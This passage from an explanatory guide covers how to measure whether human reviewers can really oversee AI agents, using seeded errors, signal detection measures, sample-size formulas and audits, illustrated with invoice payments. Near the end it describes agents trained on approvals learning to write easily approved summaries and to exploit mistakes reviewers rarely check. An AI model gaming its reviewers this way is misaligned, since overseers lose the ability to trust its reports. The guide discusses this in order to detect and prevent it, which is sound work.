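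Competence includes knowing the work as well as the software. Sterz and colleagues recommend training that shows people the system's errors, which can help them recognize similar ones later. Real invoices that the agent booked wrongly would probably be more useful to the clerk than instruction in using the menus.

Incentives are the hardest to regulate. Article 26 covers authority, competence and support, but Sterz and colleagues find little in the Act, apart from its penalties for violations, that corresponds directly to their condition of fitting intentions. One of their examples is a hiring manager who must pick the best candidates and also guard against unfairness by the system that ranks them, two duties that can conflict. A clerk whose bonus depends on paying suppliers promptly faces a similar conflict when deciding whether to approve Harlow's payment.

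Accountability can also backfire. If overriding the system means filing a report, a reviewer who has doubts but can't fully explain them may let the output stand. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), a study based on design workshops, acknowledges that designers may not be able to stop people with conflicting interests from overseeing badly, though more satisfying work could make good intentions more likely. The employer can do more, for example by recognizing that a reviewer who held a payment for a good reason did good work, even if the account turns out to be genuine.

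### Whether oversight rules do more harm than good

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that legal requirements for human oversight can make matters worse. He reviewed 41 laws, proposals and other policy documents from around the world that call for people to oversee government algorithms, such as those that help judges decide whom to release before trial. He found that these documents rarely cite evidence that people can oversee algorithms, and that most research suggests people can't do it reliably.

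He therefore also objects that letting a government use a controversial algorithm as long as a person has the final say makes the algorithm acceptable without improving it. When the algorithm causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the employee who approved the result. The invoice company would be doing the same if it bought an agent that can't detect fraud, had a clerk approve each payment and blamed the clerk when money disappeared.

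Green would keep human oversight and allow some government algorithms. He proposes that before using one, an agency justify in writing why it suits the decision and give evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after the justification was approved.

His evidence comes from systems that make predictions or recommendations, and predates today's agents. But Anthropic later found that testers stopped only about 14% of dangerous commands, which suggests the same conclusion. Sterz and colleagues read the research as more mixed, and cite cases where people did catch a system's errors. Their main reply is that nobody can sensibly defend or dismiss oversight without saying what would make it effective. Regulators and courts can check the four conditions they propose. For example, an inspector can find out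 whether the "hold" button stops a payment, whether the clerk is allowed to use it, and how many minutes the clerk has for each decision.

This answers only part of Green's objection. Oversight can look adequate in an inspection and still miss most errors. Article 14 requires effective oversight but doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Green's demand for evidence before adoption is the stronger safeguard, and it is compatible with the four conditions. Before relying on its reviewers' approval, a company can voluntarily meet this demand by measuring how many planted errors they find.

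Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for preventing a harm only if they had the power to prevent it, knew enough about the situation and were in control of their own actions. On this view, a clerk who approved the message "Supplier details updated. Continue?" without seeing either account number isn't morally responsible for the lost $20,000. The responsibility lies with whoever decided that the clerk should approve payments on so little information. Sterz and colleagues caution that legal responsibility may differ.

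## Testing whether people can really intervene

The most direct way to test whether oversight works is to deliberately add mistakes, called *seeded errors*, to the work and count how many of them the reviewers stop. A seeded error might be an invoice with an altered account number. Companies often rely instead on numbers that are easier to collect.

### Numbers that mislead on their own

An approval rate doesn't separate the quality of the agent's work from the quality of the review. If five payments in 1,000 are bad, a perfect reviewer has an approval rate of 99.5%, and someone who approves everything without reading it has a rate of 100%. That difference is easy to miss in a monthly report.

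User satisfaction can be a misleading measure of whether people can intervene. In the meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, people resisted the AI system's mistakes best with the designs they liked least. Confidence isn't much more reliable. Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers were highly confident in 79% of the cases where they missed a silent defect. Satisfaction and confidence are still worth measuring alongside a count of errors caught. For example, a drop in satisfaction may mean that reviewers are about to switch the prompts off.

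### Six better measures

| Measure | How to compute it | Example from the invoice run |
|---|---|---|
| Seeded errors caught | Seeded errors the reviewer stopped ÷ seeded errors they received | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Sound proposals wrongly refused | Sound proposals refused ÷ sound proposals received | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| Time to a correct decision | Median time from opening a request to giving the right answer, reported with the share of right answers | 3 minutes, with 84 of 100 right |
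| Questions that changed the outcome | Questions whose answer changed what the agent did ÷ questions asked | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Decisions that came too late | Requests that left less time than the reviewer needed to act ÷ requests with a deadline | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Harm that got through | Losses from bad actions nobody stopped, minus anything recovered | $20,000 lost, $5,000 recovered: $15,000 |

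An error counts as caught only if the reviewer prevented the harm. A clerk who notices a strange account number and approves the payment anyway hasn't caught the error. Passing a doubtful payment to the right person is different from refusing it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) counts holding or cancelling work that breaks no written rule as a false alarm, and recommends raising the matter with whoever owns the decision instead.

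The software can store the agent's best guess before it sends a question, then compare the guess with the answer to see whether the question changed the outcome. If the guess was October to December and the clerk gives the same answer, the question changed nothing. But even if few questions change the outcome, that doesn't prove they were unnecessary. For example, calling suppliers to check new bank details is worthwhile even if 99 in 100 requests to change them are genuine.

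Tests should count late decisions separately because paying more attention wouldn't prevent them. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) classifies failures between people and agents. Of 695 coded items, 60 involved a problem that people could see but had no real chance to stop in time, and another 42 involved a failed attempt to stop the agent or take over.

The last measure is closest to the purpose of oversight. *Keeping an Eye on AI* judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. This measure can differ a lot from the number of errors caught. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 29% of the planted errors that were off by two points, but 55% of those off by four. In payments, more harmful errors aren't easier to spot in this way, because a wrong account number looks the same on a $200 invoice as on a $20,000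 one.

### Better judgment or just more suspicion

A reviewer can catch more errors simply by refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which supplied the decision criterion *c* used earlier, separates this from real skill. *Sensitivity*, written *d*′, measures how well someone distinguishes bad work from sound work:

*d*′ = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

Here *H* is the share of seeded errors caught and *F* is the share of sound proposals wrongly refused. As before, *Z* converts a share into standard deviations. Because *Z* is infinite at 0% and 100%, analysts usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total, so 12 of 20 becomes 12.5 ÷ 21. The same formula as before gives *c* from these two shares, and a lower value means the reviewer refuses more readily.

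| Reviewer | Errors caught | Sound payments refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk A | 12 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 1.5 | 0.51 |
| Clerk B | 16 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 1.3 | −0.14 |

Clerk B catches more errors but is no better at telling errors from correct work. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models that oversee other AI systems, points out that a single accuracy score can't show this.

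The company's choice of clerk should depend on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose five payments in 1,000 are fraudulent, each missed fraud costs $20,000, and wrongly holding a sound payment costs $10. Clerk A misses two frauds and holds about 100 sound payments, for a total cost of about $41,000. Clerk B misses one and holds about 300, for about $23,000. But if the five payments had wrong account codes that cost $10 each to fix, instead of being fraudulent, Clerk A's mistakes would cost about $1,000 and Clerk B's about $3,000.

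### How many seeded errors are enough

A reviewer who catches 12 of 20 seeded errors has a catch rate of 60%, but the 95% interval runs from about 39% to 78%. This is the *Wilson interval*, a standard formula for proportions:

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

*p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of seeded errors, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A mediocre design and a good one could easily both produce a score of 12. More errors narrow the interval, but slowly:

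| Seeded errors, with 60% caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 20 | 39% to 78% |
| 50 | 46% to 72% |
| 100 | 50% to 69% |
| 200 | 53% to 67% |
| 400 | 55% to 65% |

Comparing two designs takes even more. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, each design needs roughly this many seeded errors:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

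Detecting a difference between true catch rates of 60% and 80% takes about 80 errors per design, compared with about 350 for 60% and 70%, and about 1,470 for 60% and 65%. Hossain and colleagues had 120 unsafe requests per interface, which helps explain why they couldn't be sure that reorganizing the facts reduced unsafe approvals.

Even these figures are too low if each clerk reviews many errors, because one clerk's results tend to be similar and so provide less information about the design than the same number of results from different clerks. The usual correction multiplies the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ, where *m* is the number of errors per person and ρ (rho) is how similar one person's results are. With 20 errors each and a ρ of 0.1, the 350 becomes about 1,000, which requires about 50 clerks per design, more than most companies have. Fewer clerks are needed if each one uses both designs,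 because each person's results with one design can then be compared with their own results with the other.

Small tests can still expose bad oversight. If a clerk catches 3 of 20 errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 5% to 36%, so the company can conclude that the clerk misses most errors of that kind.

Low scores on tests of human intervention wouldn't be unusual. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the errors planted in AI-drafted messages to patients. The experts in *EduPanel* caught 44% of wrong ratings overall and objected to 10% of correct ones. Anthropic's testers stopped about 14% of dangerous commands.

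### A test before deployment

A team that is about to deploy an agent can test its oversight in seven steps:

1. Test the controls without a reviewer. Connect the agent to a test bank account, press "hold" and "stop" at different moments, and check the log for what went through.
2. Prepare the cases. Include wrong values, missing steps, and facts that change while a request is waiting. Add sound payments that look unusual. Two people should agree on the right answer to each.
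3. Block every seeded payment from leaving the company, whatever the clerk chooses.
4. Set the pass mark in advance, such as catching 80% of changed bank accounts while refusing no more than 10% of sound payments.
5. Mix the cases into a full shift of ordinary work, done by the people who will have the job. Tell them that seeded errors will appear, but not when.
6. Reveal each seeded error as soon as the clerk has decided, before anyone telephones a real supplier about it.
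7. Trace every miss to its cause. *Keeping an Eye on AI* separates three things to check: whether the information was available, whether the reviewer noticed it, and whether they interpreted it correctly. Adding data to the screen helps only if it was missing.

The results of a test with planted errors depend heavily on which errors are chosen. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in research papers, notes that nobody knows how closely such errors resemble natural ones. Every system had difficulty catching omissions. A company can start from its own past mistakes, but its records contain only the ones someone found. Dividing the recorded number of each type of mistake by the rate at which reviewers catch that type gives a rough estimate of the true number. If the records list six wrong account codes and two duplicate payments, and reviewers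 catch 60% of wrong codes but only 20% of duplicates, there were probably about ten of each.

The share of errors in the test matters too, because when errors are rare, people miss a larger share of them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the researchers cut the share of images containing a target from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer "nothing there" (by 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell targets from other items didn't reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts, so the true average may be lower. Searching images also differs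 from reading payment requests. Even so, a test in which half the payments are bad probably overestimates how well reviewers catch bad payments when they are rare.

Testing is slow if seeded requests are kept realistically rare. If a clerk answers ten requests a day and one in 20 is seeded, collecting 20 results takes 40 working days. A sensible compromise is to run a concentrated test before launch and seed requests at a low rate afterwards.

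Seeding may also help people find real errors. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to look for a letter T that appeared in 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 displays with known targets and feedback. Further experiments suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common and was limited to targets resembling the seeded ones. Airports use a similar system called Threat Image Projection, which adds fake weapons to X-ray images of luggage.

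If seeding keeps clerks alert, their scores will overstate how well they would do without it. Seeding also shouldn't replace a second approver for large payments. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that, in simulated screening, inserting known cases improved detection no more than having a second person read the images.

### Auditing a system already in use

An auditor should plant test errors independently instead of accepting the company's own score. The US Transportation Security Administration, which screens airline passengers, ran covert tests of its screeners. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that an independent contractor's tests indicated the agency's own results had probably overstated how well the screeners performed. Some airports had also failed to report required test data.

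The auditor then needs a random sample of past decisions, including refusals and requests that expired. The UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's profile but rejects another with one click because of a low automated score. In the invoice run, an auditor who examined only approved payments would miss a freelancer whose money the clerk held without reading her contract.

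For each decision in the sample, the auditor can recreate the screen the reviewer saw and show it to a competent person who doesn't know the outcome. If that person can't decide correctly either, the problem is in the request. Comparing the times of the request, the answer and the payment shows which decisions came too late. The auditor should also start from known losses, such as a supplier's complaint, and work back to find who could have prevented them.

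*Keeping an Eye on AI* includes a template for recording who monitors a system, who decides and how they can intervene. Filling it in for a hiring system revealed that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other.

### Comparing two interfaces

For a fair comparison, both interfaces should show the same facts. If the new screen also includes each supplier's payment history, people may score better because of the history rather than the layout. On each interface, people should review sound and bad cases in realistic proportions, at the speed and volume of a normal day. Sessions should be long enough for people to tire, and the company should analyze the results from the last hour separately.

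Errors differ widely in difficulty, so an interface can look better just because it was tested on easier ones. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, people fixed between 8% and 75% of silent defects, depending on the task. Half the reviewers should therefore see each case in the old interface and the other half in the new one. Half should also start with the new interface, so that practice doesn't favor either one.

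The results should include both sensitivity (*d*′) and response bias (*c*), since Benk and Miller found designs that were equal in accuracy but differed in how readily people said yes. The display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested improved speed and confidence, but people found no more errors with it, so a company that measured only speed and confidence would have chosen it anyway.

The company also needs to know how the clerk does without the agent, and how the agent does without the clerk. Otherwise, it can't tell whether the review adds anything. It also can't predict from the agent's score alone how much review the agent needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

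### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published from 2020 to 2023, that compared people with AI help to people or AI systems working alone. People with AI help did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were in decision tasks, while tasks that involved creating content tended to show gains. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023.

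The same pattern has since appeared in a much larger set of experiments on generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describes a system of AI agents that finds new studies and updates the results. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. People with AI help outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 comparisons also tested the AI alone, and in those, people with AI help performed 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone.

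The results varied widely between experiments, and the researchers checked the agents' work on only 30 papers at each stage. Probably few of the experiments resembled a clerk approving payments. Still, two large reviews of mostly different studies both found that adding a person to a capable AI system can make decisions worse. Combinations of a person and an AI system did better when each handled a different part of the task, though other features of those experiments may explain this association. The pattern fits a workflow where the agent matches invoices and a person calls the supplier.

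These experiments may also underestimate people who have time to learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study had one session of 30 cases and never told participants whether they were right. Only ten studies gave such feedback. When people received explanations from the AI system but no feedback, the two together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When people received both explanations and feedback, the two together did better by 0.3 standard deviations, although that estimate is uncertain and no study directly compared feedback with no feedback.

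Feedback has a drawback when errors are rare. Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the result after every case made them even more inclined to answer "nothing there", probably because nearly every message confirmed that nothing was wrong. The company could instead tell clerks promptly about each error they missed, without confirming every correct approval. No experiment seems to have tested this on people who supervise agents.

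### How measurement can backfire

Seeded errors take up reviewers' time, but software can collect other warning signs from ordinary work. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking whether reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, whether people spend longer on complex cases, and whether they ask for more evidence when the stakes rise. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that an employer could reuse the data to judge performance. A company can reduce these risks by telling clerks what it records, reporting results by interface or team, and keeping individual scores out of pay decisions. Clerks should see their own results.

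A measure that becomes a target soon stops measuring what it was meant to. A clerk whose bonus depends on catching seeded errors can earn it most easily by refusing anything unusual, and one whose bonus depends on reading time can leave the window open and walk away. Clerks may also learn to recognize the seeded errors, or treat a real fraud as another test. Changing the errors often and always reporting wrong refusals would help, but the best protection is to attach no reward to the score.

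Training an agent on reviewers' approvals can also distort its behavior. Suppose one report in ten contains an error. When the agent lists its assumptions, reviewers reject 60% of the wrong reports and 10% of the sound ones. When it writes a smooth summary instead, they reject 30% of the wrong reports and 3% of the sound ones. Reviewers therefore approve 85% of reports with the list and 94% with the summary, so training on approvals would favor the summary, even though reviewers would then approve 70% of the wrong reports instead of 40%.

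An agent could also learn which mistakes reviewers rarely check for. Mitchell and colleagues recommend checking approvals against independent measures of oversight before using them in training. For example, a developer could give little weight to approvals from sessions where the reviewer missed the seeded errors. They also suggest checking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewer tires. Another test they suggest is to give the agent impossible tasks, such as summarizing a deleted file, and see whether it admits failure.

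### Symptoms, likely causes and changes to try

| Symptom | Likely cause | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers approve almost everything within seconds | Too many routine requests | Move routine cases to fixed rules, then seed errors among the rest |
| Complex cases take no longer than simple ones | The request hides what is different | Put the consequence and the changed values first |
| The catch rate falls during a session | Fatigue | Shorter sessions, breaks and rotation |
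| Reviewers catch more errors but refuse more sound work | More suspicion, not better judgment | Add evidence that separates the two, and compare *d*′ |
| Reviewers see the relevant fact but miss the error | They don't recognize what it means | Train them on real mistakes from the same work |
| The right answer arrives after the action | Late request, wrong recipient or no hold | Ask earlier, name a deputy and block the action until someone answers |
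| Reviewers press "stop" but the action goes through | The control doesn't reach the running tool | Enforce the stop in the software that carries out the action |
| Answers rarely change what the agent does | The agent asks about things it could find out | Check what information it receives before it asks |
| The agent asks little, but people correct a lot afterwards | It guesses without noticing the gap | Make it settle known ambiguities before it starts |
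| Satisfaction and confidence are high, but the catch rate is low | A polished display that discourages checking | Mark what is unknown, and have the reviewer work out one figure first |
| Reviewers catch seeded errors but miss real ones | The seeded errors are too easy to recognize | Base new ones on recent incidents, and let an outsider choose some |
| Approvals rise after a model update, but errors don't fall | The agent's reports have become easier to approve | Compare reports with the action log, and stop training on unchecked approvals |
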